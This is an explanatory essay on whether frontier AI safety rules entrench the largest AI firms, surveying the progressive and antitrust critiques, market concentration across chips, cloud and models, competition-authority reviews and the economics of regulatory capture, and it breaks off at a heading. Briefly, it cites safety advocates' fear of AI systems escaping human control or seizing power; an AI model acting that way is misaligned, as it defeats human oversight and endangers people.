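# Does AI safety regulation entrench the largest AI companies? The progressive and antitrust critique

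## What do critics say safety regulation does for large AI firms?

In the mid-2020s, governments began to write rules for the most capable AI systems, mainly because they feared that such systems could help someone make a biological weapon, disable infrastructure or escape human control. Critics on the political left have objected to these rules almost from the beginning. Many of them study algorithmic discrimination, organize workers or specialize in competition policy. They accept AI regulation in general but argue that this kind serves the companies it should restrain. They say that a few large firms help write the rules, that the rules keep rivals out, and that public debate about future disasters leaves little room to discuss corporate power or the damage AI products already do.

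A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable of its time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Frontier safety regulation aims to prevent catastrophic harm from such models. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Present harms are those AI already causes. The AI Now Institute, the New York research organization that has done the most to develop the critique, reports that nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care group, stopped the rollout of a program that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed.

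Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing enough business to make the move unprofitable. A software company has some market power if it adds unrequested AI features to a subscription, raises the price and keeps its customers.

Entrenchment is a lasting rise in an established firm's protection from rivals, whether or not anyone intended it. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The current dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, illustrates the difference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that these models are harder to keep safe because a developer cannot revoke access or update safeguards after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*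 (2026) points out that labs selling closed models also stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones. If a legislature banned open releases purely because it found Amodei's reasoning persuasive, the closed labs would be more entrenched, but this would not be regulatory capture. It would be capture if those labs drafted the ban and steered it past officials who knew it did little for safety.

### Four claims in one charge

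People tend to make the charge in one breath. It contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The AI industry is already concentrated, so that a few firms control the chips, cloud computing or models on which everyone else depends.
2. Safety rules cost small firms more than large ones, relative to their means.
3. Large firms shape the rules.
4. Attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms and market power.

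None of these claims follows from the others. The industry could be concentrated because data centers are expensive, even if a safety law exempted small developers and did nothing to worsen the imbalance. Large firms could have enormous influence over lawmakers and use it to weaken rules, which would also reduce the burden on their smaller competitors. A regulator who was never lobbied might still require, say, five million dollars' worth of testing before each release, which a large firm could easily afford but a start-up could not. And talk of extinction could push discrimination off the political agenda even in a country that never passed a safety law.

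The claim about concentration is also disputed, though critics often treat it as settled. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, argues in *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* that lasting market power in AI has proved hard to gain. It cites OpenAI's lead among consumers and Anthropic's apparent lead in services for businesses as evidence that the older technology giants have not locked up the market. Critics answer that both challengers depend on those giants, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about whether a company still counts as a rival to the giants when one of them funds it.

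One of the more suspicious versions of this critique comes from Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. He compares AI executives to the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by demanding more research. He argues that AI executives have reversed the tactic by playing up future danger, which makes current harm look small and makes them look like the only people able to control what they have built. Even he doubts that they agreed on this in secret, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

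An executive who warns of catastrophe has much the same effect on the debate whether or not the fear is sincere. Evidence about motive, which fills much of the press coverage, therefore settles less than one might expect. Whether Amodei believes what he says about risk does not affect whether a given rule raises his competitors' costs.

### Who makes the charge, and what they want

AI ethics researchers come to this critique from studying systems already in use, where they have documented discriminatory and faulty models. According to the article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, they commonly argue that warnings about extinction oversell the industry's products and distract from their immediate effects. They clashed openly with safety researchers over this in 2023. They mostly want enforcement of existing laws and protection for people subject to automated decisions.

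The AI Now Institute describes several campaigns in which labor organizations won a say over how employers use AI. Hollywood writers and actors struck in 2023 and obtained contract language on generative AI. Nurses in Los Angeles secured a commitment from University of Southern California hospitals not to replace them with it. In Pennsylvania, a union local negotiated a worker board to oversee the state government's use of AI tools. These campaigns target employers and have little to do with frontier safety rules. Unions matter to the critique mainly as evidence for the claim about attention, because they have many demands about present harms and legislatures have limited time.

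Competition-policy groups are most concerned with ownership. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* traces the problem to six "gatekeeper" corporations: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute wants them to be required to serve all customers on equal terms and make their products work with those of other firms, under rules roughly like those the United States once applied to railroads and telephone companies. Legal scholars, including Narechania and Sitaraman in *An Antimonopoly Approach* (2024), have developed a broader program of this kind.

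By 2026 this criticism had spread from specialists to the general left-of-center press. Noah (2026), in the summary line of *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compared two open letters that appeared four days apart in July 2026. One, whose first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of open-weight models. The other, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from employees of frontier companies and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Scott fears the second plan would make a small circle of companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules".

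The comparison also complicates the charge, though Scott does not use it that way. Some of the largest firms want fewer restrictions on open models, and others want more scrutiny of them. Large AI firms do not share a single interest in safety regulation, so anyone who says that a rule entrenches them has to say which firms it entrenches.

Some libertarian critics use similar language. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, has accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, the investor Joe Lonsdale warns of an oligopoly. These critics raise capture as a reason to hold back on safety rules, whereas the progressive and antitrust critics want different or stronger regulation,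 written by someone other than the companies.

### The argument of *Artificial Power*

*Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's June 2025 report (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), is the fullest single statement of the progressive case. About fifty people contributed or gave feedback, and the list shows how far the groups above overlap. It includes the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, Chris Nielsen of National Nurses United, and Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that the report treats with some suspicion.

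Brennan and colleagues write that at the start of 2023, challengers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection seemed ready to disrupt the market. Two years later, the field consisted of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic with their big backers. They argue that the market became concentrated because the industry improves its models mostly by adding computing power and data, and the large technology companies already controlled both, along with the routes to customers.

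The AI Now Institute makes its central accusation against the safety agenda in the report's chapter on regulation. In its account, companies insisted in 2023 that they were worried about safety and wanted regulation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential. Governments and philanthropists took up existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The institute argues that this concern often eclipsed the many material harms and drew effort away from enforcing existing law, while giving officials and companies a reason to work together. Most of what followed was voluntary and led by industry. The new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States developed testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, and governments came to accept that they should regulate in step with the industry's own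 experts.

In 2024, California's SB 1047 tested the companies' sincerity about regulation. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry fought it, Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it a hedged endorsement, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the institute, Altman went within fifteen months from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision.

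The institute saw a similar pattern in Washington. The Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, which Kak and Myers West, the institute's co-executive directors, called a stalling tactic that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed-door process dominated by industry.

The SB 1047 episode is good evidence that large firms try to influence safety rules. It is poor evidence that such rules protect them, since companies do not usually fight hard against rules that shield them from competition. The institute does not really claim otherwise. It complains that the safety agenda produced cooperation in place of binding law, and that the companies lost their enthusiasm when binding law came near. The evidence about the safety institutes is more ambiguous. Testers can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer, so a captured institute and an independent one would both be expected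 to have an agreement with Anthropic. It would be more telling to know whether an institute could publish results that a company disliked, or hold up a release.

A companion chapter, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, argues that the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, keeps investment flowing to the firms with the most computing power. It argues that warnings of existential risk have the same effect because they make flawed products seem all-powerful. In its account, the warnings also feed the idea of an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

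This part of the case has aged worst. In 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI had no profitable uses, nor any "on the horizon", and their chapter on AGI relied on a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. Models have improved a great deal since then, and by July 2026 employees were warning in *Pacing the Frontier* that leading companies may be close to automating AI research itself. Brennan and colleagues say that their argument about power stands whether or not the technology works well. That seems right for concentration and lobbying, but less clearly right for existential risk, because alarm about AI systems is harder to explain as salesmanship the more capable they turn out to be.

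The AI Now Institute prefers flat prohibitions, such as bans on using AI to deny health insurance claims and on using surveillance data to set wages. It also wants independent testing at every stage of a system's life, and it would bar cloud companies from competing in the market for AI models. It distrusts audits and risk assessments because it thinks they have often strengthened industry leaders and need a well-staffed regulator to work. That objection applies directly to frontier safety laws, since a law like SB 53 consists largely of duties to write plans and file reports. But the only support the institute cites at this point is its own earlier report on audits, so a skeptic would want more evidence.

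### What safety advocates fear, and how they reply

Safety advocates include academics, nonprofits and employees of AI companies. In a review of the debate, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil summarize the advocates' worst case as an AI system that acts on its own, seeks power, and takes control of critical infrastructure or humanity. Many advocates also worry that people could use a capable model to cause mass harm.

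They generally do not trust the companies to prevent this, because the companies are competing with each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes commercial pressure that risks a race to the bottom on safety. This is a collective action problem. An article in Lawfare explains that every lab might be better off if all of them slowed down, but each may believe that it is more careful than the others and so conclude that it should keep going. Appeals to conscience do little to change this reasoning. The article's example is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, called on labs to pause. The policy essay *Radical Optionality* argues that the gravest risks fall largely on people outside the transaction, and that markets handle such risks badly. Only a government can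 make all the labs slow down or pay for precautions at the same time.

Advocates of safety regulation respond to the charge of entrenchment mainly by arguing that rules aimed at the largest developers restrain them. SB 1047 covered only those companies, as the AI Now Institute itself acknowledges. Some advocates also have a record of fighting the big labs. Encode, a nonprofit whose general counsel was a central figure behind SB 53, has scrutinized OpenAI's restructuring of its nonprofit and opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Many of those who fear extinction respond to the charge of distraction by arguing that AI can do harm now and still threaten everyone later, so people don't have to choose between the two concerns.

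The reply about large developers answers the claim about unequal costs fairly well, at least where a law spares small firms. But a rule that restrains a company can still entrench it, if compliance costs the company less than the competition it would otherwise face. The reply also does not address the claim about attention. Even if two concerns are logically compatible, a legislature may not find time for both.

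Some safety advocates also worry that racing makes labs careless, and suggest that rivals should be free to coordinate. Competition-policy critics object to this idea. Felstead looks for ways that American antitrust policy could accommodate such coordination. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. AI companies later called for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, described as a ruse.

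## How concentrated is the AI industry?

The AI industry has four layers, often called the AI stack. Some companies design chips, cloud companies install the chips in data centers and rent out the computing power, developers use that power to train models, and other companies build applications on the models. A firm can dominate one layer and struggle in another, so a single concentration figure for the whole industry would mean little. Google, Amazon and Microsoft work in all four layers, which is much of why critics worry about them.

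### Chips

Nvidia, whose graphics processors became the standard hardware for AI, is by far the largest supplier of AI chips, but estimates of its share differ. The research organization Epoch AI attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives about three-fifths. A Chinese financial news service, 财联社, in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), puts Nvidia at about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, or specialized AI chips. Most of the gap probably exists because Epoch AI also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design and have mostly used themselves. For a start-up buying chips, Nvidia's share is closer to 90 percent. Both figures are approximate. Epoch AI warns in the notes to *AI Chip Sales* that chip companies do not consistently disclose sales and that most of its estimates could be off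 by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Nvidia's lead comes partly from software. Its programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a customer who switches chips may have to rewrite a lot of code. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites a company estimate of four million CUDA developers in 2023. Nvidia and its rival AMD both rely on outside manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, and Nvidia's long relationship with TSMC secures it scarce capacity on the most advanced production lines. Cailian Press (财联社) reports a price of about $30,000 for a high-end Nvidia chip and a profit margin of 75 percent, about 20 points above its nearest competitor's. Margins this high suggest market power, but they also attract entrants, and about 150 companies are now developing AI chips.

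Nvidia's most serious challengers include its own customers. When FTC staff wrote in January 2025, customers could only rent time on the AI chips designed by Google, Amazon or Microsoft through those companies' clouds, not buy the chips. Google now sells its chips, called TPUs, to outsiders. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in late October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them, and a stock-market filing tied roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments to them.

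AMD was also winning customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training models to running them (inference), where many start-ups hope to compete. If Nvidia does lose ground, a good share of it may go to Google, which would do little to ease concerns about the technology giants.

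### Cloud computing

Amazon held 28 percent of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure at the end of 2025, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Their combined share rose from 61 percent in late 2023 to 63 percent two years later, according to the firm's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 67 percent, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which uses data from the same firm. The three still compete with each other, and over that year Amazon lost two points while Google gained two.

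The best-known newcomer is CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips. In about two years it grew from almost nothing to over $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue and entered the top ten, but it still has little more than 1 percent of the market.

These figures cover every kind of cloud computing, including company websites and payroll systems. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter, most of it on its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Chinese firms own just over 5 percent.

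The industry is concentrated mainly because AI infrastructure is so expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, which consumes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Few other firms have profits that large. A large cloud company also takes less risk with each data center, because it can rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if a customer fails.

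### Models and the natural-monopoly argument

In 2023 the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that a single firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) Their argument starts from costs. Training a model is very expensive, and serving one more customer is cheap. If F is the fixed cost of developing the model, c the cost of each unit of use and q the number of units sold, then

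average cost = F/q + c.

If a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per unit to run, a firm that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $11 per unit, while a firm that sells a billion has an average cost of $2 and can undercut the smaller one. Vipra and Korinek also listed other barriers, including scarce data, computing power and talent, and first-mover advantages. They were partly answering a leaked memo from a Google engineer, who had claimed in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant protection from competitors. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, partly because of open-weight models.

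When Vipra and Korinek set out their theory three years ago, OpenAI was the clear leader. By July 2026 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis was describing a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, with both adding about the same amount of recurring revenue each month, according to *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although it had spent less than half as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in each of the two previous years. Moving first did not protect OpenAI for long, but a market with two leaders is still concentrated, and Vipra and Korinek had allowed for "a small number of" producers as well as for one.

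Their account of costs seems to have been correct. SemiAnalysis puts gross margins above 85 percent when developers sell direct access to their models, so running a model costs less than 15 cents per dollar of those sales. But these costs don't necessarily lead to monopoly. Even if one firm could serve everyone most cheaply, several can survive when demand is large enough for each to recover its fixed costs, and demand has grown enormously. The leader also has to pay the fixed cost again within months, when its model goes out of date, so a rival with enough money can catch up in the next round. Much of that money comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, however, so the number of frontier developers depends partly on how many large technology companies want to fund one.

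The lead changes hands often. In July 2026, Google's best model trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, though only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1," October 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which then took first place.

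Prices are falling steeply for any fixed level of ability. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a common test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) to use in November 2022 and seven cents in October 2024. That is strong evidence of competition behind the frontier. It is weaker evidence of competition among the newest models, where an 85 percent margin suggests that customers still pay far more than the running cost. The price of renting AI chips, by contrast, rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI links to rapid expansion by OpenAI and Anthropic.

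Chinese open-weight models are the other main source of pressure. The best of them trail the leading American models by several months, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has acknowledged that one of them, Kimi K3, is competitive. Any company with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, so customers who don't need the most advanced models have many potential suppliers. Chinese developers got this close despite how little computing power Chinese firms own, though they can rent more abroad.

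The model layer could still become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half. But the leading two are expanding faster than the industry. If they started at 20 percent and grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would use about 80 percent within five years, leaving little room for other developers. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, since chip factories and investors might not keep up.

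### Applications

Applications are the most crowded layer of the industry. A start-up can sell a legal assistant or a customer-service bot without training a model, because it can rent one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run online catalogs of models to rent. The delivery company DoorDash built a voice assistant through Amazon's catalog.

Large firms have two advantages here. First, they already have customers. Google puts AI answers in its search results, Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, and Amazon has a chatbot in its shopping app. Second, they may own the model a competitor's product depends on. SemiAnalysis found that programming accounts for over 70 percent of the revenue AI developers earn from direct access to their models. OpenAI sells its own programming tool, Codex, so a company that builds a rival tool on OpenAI's models is competing with its supplier. The competition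 economist Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, argued that start-ups in this layer, however many, would not disperse the power of the firms above them in the supply chain. That seems right as long as the start-ups have few suppliers to choose from, but they have rather more now than in 2024.

### Investment without a merger

When one large company buys another in the United States, it generally has to notify the government first, and regulators can object. An investor that takes a minority stake without gaining control can often avoid having to notify. Caffarra pointed out that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023 without having to make a merger filing, and argued that lawyers had deliberately structured such deals to avoid giving the investor control. In her view, investing in a promising start-up gives a large company an early look at new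 technology, a fallback if its own research fails, and close ties to a future rival. In other deals, large companies hired a start-up's leading staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

The FTC used its legal power to demand information in January 2024, sending orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Its staff published their findings a year later. They studied three partnerships, for which these were the publicly reported sums at the time:

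| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

In these deals, a cloud company invests in a developer, which agrees to spend a large part of the money on the investor's computing services (right-hand column). Staff called this "circular spending". It reduces the investor's potential losses and secures a major customer.

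These contracts also gave the cloud companies equity, shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to receive exclusive or preferential treatment. At least one developer effectively could not release a new model on its own before offering it on its partner's cloud, and at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The developers got discounted computing power and engineering help in return.

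FTC staff named three concerns. A cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing power or talent. The contracts and the technical work behind them could make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers. And the investors, which all build their own models, could see sensitive information about a competitor's technology, finances and customers.

Staff presented these as areas to watch and did not find that anyone had broken the law. All five commissioners voted to release the report, but *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, disagreed with part of it. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

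Later deals weaken the second concern. OpenAI, which once used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power from xAI, a direct competitor. An investor can also get the worse side of a deal. SemiAnalysis blames some of Google's difficulties in mid-2026 on a promise to supply Anthropic with up to a million advanced chips, with no right to take them back when Google ran short for its own models. Still, a developer that spreads its business over Amazon, Google and Microsoft gains bargaining power with each but remains dependent on the same few companies.

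### What competition authorities have concluded

Several other authorities have studied the same market. Most found similar risks, and few have acted on them.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began earliest, with an initial report on foundation models in September 2023 that proposed principles for keeping the market open, such as access to inputs and freedom to switch. By its April 2024 update, the CMA was more worried. It had counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving the same group of large technology firms, and it warned that these firms could use control of chips, computing power or routes to customers to shield themselves from competition. It then examined individual deals. It cleared Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and decided that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached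 the same view of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

France's competition authority opened its inquiry in February 2024 and issued an advisory opinion that June. It found high barriers to entry, including the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software, and suggested that the European Commission consider applying the EU's digital markets rules to cloud services that offer access to AI models.

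The Commission asked for evidence in January 2024 and published a policy brief in September. It too declined to treat Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. It has been more willing to act on conduct. In December 2025 it opened antitrust investigations into Meta's terms for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp and Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

In June 2025, Japan's Fair Trade Commission published a report on generative AI that covered computing power, data, models and applications. It decided to keep monitoring the market. India's Competition Commission published a study that October. The Indian commission noted that computing power and data were concentrated, paid particular attention to algorithms that might help firms collude on prices, and encouraged companies to audit their own systems.

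In most of these merger cases, the authority decided that it had no merger to review and left open whether the deal harmed competition, so the record does not prove that the partnerships are harmless. The test in merger law is control, and the investors had arranged to have influence without it. On the other hand, the market studies mostly describe what large firms could do to rivals, with much less evidence that the firms have done it.

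### Which layers are still contested?

Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If Nvidia's share of the chip market is the same as its share of AI computing power, Nvidia alone adds about 3,600 to that market's score. The three largest cloud companies add about 1,420 to the cloud market's score, based on their shares in late 2025. If no other provider holds more than 5 percent, the cloud total cannot exceed about 1,600, which is moderately concentrated. This probably understates concentration in cloud computing for AI, since ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud spending in general.

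Reliable market shares for frontier models are harder to find, but two developers splitting a market evenly would score 5,000 on the index, so the model layer could look more concentrated than chips. Yet SemiAnalysis ranked Google fifth in July 2026, and in October Google briefly had the top model on another firm's ranking. The index measures firms' size at one moment, so it can miss how easily a large firm could lose its position.

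In chips and cloud, a few firms have large shares and their positions change slowly, though Google's chip sales have made the chip market less settled than it was. Few firms develop frontier models, but that market is much more contested, and competition among developers behind the frontier is fierce. Almost anyone can build applications, though companies that already have customers have an advantage. Frontier safety laws apply mainly to model developers, so they affect the layer where the leaders are least secure and where a rule that favored them could make the most difference.

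## How can a safety rule favour the largest firms?

A safety rule costs most of the companies it covers money, including the largest. It can still leave the largest better off if it costs their rivals more or drives some of them out of the market. Economists worked out most of this theory between 1971 and 1984, with industries such as oil and trucking in mind. Critics of AI regulation still rely on it.

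### Why a company might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He listed four things an industry can get from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Cash draws new firms into the industry to claim a share of it, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry instead.

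That is too strong as a general law, and an essay in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition policy, cites it as the prime example of Stigler's overclaiming. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman later took a milder view, that even rules that improve safety on balance can reduce competition, because large firms cope better with the paperwork and expense. Stigler himself noticed that small firms can also benefit from regulation, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. Exemptions for small AI developers fit the same pattern.

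Stigler was mostly concerned with what a whole industry wants. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained how one firm can gain at the expense of others. A firm that tries to ruin its competitors by cutting prices loses money at once and may never recover it. If it can raise their costs instead, they sell less, and it can immediately charge more or take some of their customers, even if they stay in the market.

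In their model, one large firm competes with many small ones. A rule that raises costs is sure to benefit the large firm if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost:

ΔMC / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the large firm's average cost, and σ is the large firm's market share. The elasticities ε and η measure how strongly customers and small producers respond to price. With σ at one half, ε at 1 and η at 2, the expression in square brackets equals 2. A rule that adds $2 to the small firms' unit costs then lets the large firm charge $1 more, so it gains if its own average cost rises by less than $1. If customers respond to a higher price by giving up the product, ε is large and most of the gain disappears.

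A company that wants such a rule does better with allies who have no commercial interest in it. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how American Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down the competition. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He also thought that regulators preferred simple rules that applied to everyone, because these were easier to enforce and left less room for mistakes. This matters for small firms because a uniform rule makes no allowance for size.

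R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, and Yandle's theory works best if they are. But the bootleggers' support for Sunday closing isn't evidence of whether it reduced drinking. Similarly, a self-interested company's support for a safety rule is a reason to read the rule closely, but it is weak evidence about whether the rule makes people safer.

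### Five channels in AI

The simplest way is through fixed costs. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that members of the US House of Representatives released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, which would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. An audit costs roughly the same whether a model has a million users or a hundred million. If two audits cost $10 million, that is 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a company with $30 billion in sales, but 20 percent for a company with $50 million. The draft largely avoids this problem by covering only the biggest labs, but a rule for all developers would not. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier laws passed in California, New York and Illinois that are based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and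 the costs of duties like these are also mostly fixed.

Waiting for permission can cost a firm more than paperwork. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government power to stop a model's release. Suppose officials used such a power to hold every new model for a three-month review. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would have to raise another $60 million before its first sale, while an established lab could keep selling its previous model. But if only the most capable models needed a review, the delay could hurt the leaders by giving developers just behind the frontier three months to catch up.

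Some rules could make a rival's whole business illegal. Stigler's example was butter producers, who wanted to suppress margarine. He also found that American states in the early 1930s set stricter weight limits on trucks where trucks competed more directly with railroads. The limits were looser where roads were better, as they would also have been if legislatures cared only about protecting roads. In AI, a law might require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. OpenAI could comply by switching off access, but developers of open-weight models could not comply, so the law would remove the closed labs' cheapest competitors.

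A standard can also follow one company's existing practice. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals and cost the leading firm almost nothing. If a regulator required all developers to test for the same dangers as Anthropic, in the same order and format, Anthropic would have little to change, while its competitors might have to rebuild their testing programs. Labs do try to write the rules, and in October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft of a federal bill, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports. However, the draft let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic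 promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A high threshold for intervention benefits Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, so this provision looks more like weak regulation than a barrier to entry.

Regulators may also depend on the industry for expertise. An agency deciding whether a test for bioweapons risk is good enough will probably ask the few labs that have run one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators who know much less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them, even when nobody is corrupt. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them for much the same reason. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) raises the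 risk that companies will capture outside auditors too, so hiring them may not help.

The best data on this channel support the theory less than one might expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on AI sent to US federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least in public. But the study counted citations, which would not capture what a lab knows about its own unreleased model, and companies can also share that knowledge in private meetings.

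### How fixed costs reduce the number of firms

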